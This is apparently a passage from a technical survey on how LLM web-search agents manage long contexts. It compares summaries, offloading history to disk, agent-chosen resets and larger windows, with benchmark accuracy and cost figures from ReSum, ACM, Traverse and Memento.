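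Summarising can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the quality of the summaries. In ReSum, the untrained 3B agent had an accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH of 8.2% with the full history, 6.9% with summaries by an ordinary 30B model, and 13.7% with summaries by the same model after Wu and colleagues had trained it to summarise. Keeping only the latest 22,000 tokens worked almost as well, at 13.2%. For the 30B agent on BrowseComp, however, keeping only recent text lowered accuracy from 12.8% to 10.3%, while summaries from the trained model raised it to 16.0%.

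Failed ideas are also worth keeping, but a cautious summary can lose them. The ReSum prompt tells the summary model to leave out anything uncertain or unconfirmed. This guards against invented facts, but it may remove a promising guess or the reason for rejecting one. In an example from Traverse, an agent looking for a Japanese baseball player had searched the current roster of the Rakuten Eagles without success. Before resetting, it recorded that the current roster was probably the wrong place to look and that the player might have left the team. It then searched former players and found the right one.

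A program can also move old text out of the context without deleting it. *ACM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to compress its history, stores the original text on disk, and gives the agent a tool for asking questions about it. With an untrained 9B model, accuracy on *BrowseComp-Plus* was 57.0% with the full history, 60.8% with ReSum and 63.5% with this method. These differences are small for a test of 150 questions. Training on a stronger model's corrections raised the score to 72.7%. The summary still matters, because the stored text is useful only if the context shows the agent that there is something to look up.

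### Whether larger windows remove the need

Wu and colleagues tested this directly with a 30B agent that can use up to 128,000 tokens. They raised the limit on tool calls together with the size of the window. BrowseComp accuracy in percent was:

| Context limit | Tool calls allowed | Full history | Summaries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 40 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 6.8 |
| 48K | 60 | 32.8 | 38.2 | 5.4 |
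| 64K | 80 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 4.0 |
| 96K | 100 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 1.2 |
| 128K | 120 | 42.2 | 44.5 | 2.3 |

A larger window helped both versions and removed most of the summaries' advantage. The agent with the full history at 64K beat the one with summaries at 32K, but the 64K agent could make twice as many calls. The advantage of summaries might shrink less if the limit on calls rose faster than the window.

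Other results suggest that a shorter context can help even when the window has plenty of room. The Traverse agent has a window of 256,000 tokens and chooses when to reset its context, typically first doing so after only 67,500 tokens. It answered 65.2% of the 185 BrowseComp questions, compared with 55.0% when the program summarised automatically at 90% of the window. Part of this gain may come from searching longer, since the agent averaged 218 turns with its own resets and 112 with automatic ones. Ma and colleagues did not test automatic resets at 67,500 tokens, which would show whether the agent's choice of moment matters or only the earlier reset.

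For a fixed text such as a book, a very large window can still give the best accuracy, but it is expensive. Zhang and colleagues put whole books into the million-token window of GLM-5.3, a model roughly 100 times the size of theirs. GLM-5.3 answered 74.3% of 4,708 questions correctly, at a cost of $1,270. The full Memento system, which can also go back to an earlier note when its confidence in an answer is low, reached 67.8% for $48.

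Web search has no fixed length, so agents can fill even a larger context window. At Traverse's rate of about 1,100 tokens per turn, the 1,500 turns AREX-2 allows would need more than 1.6 million tokens.
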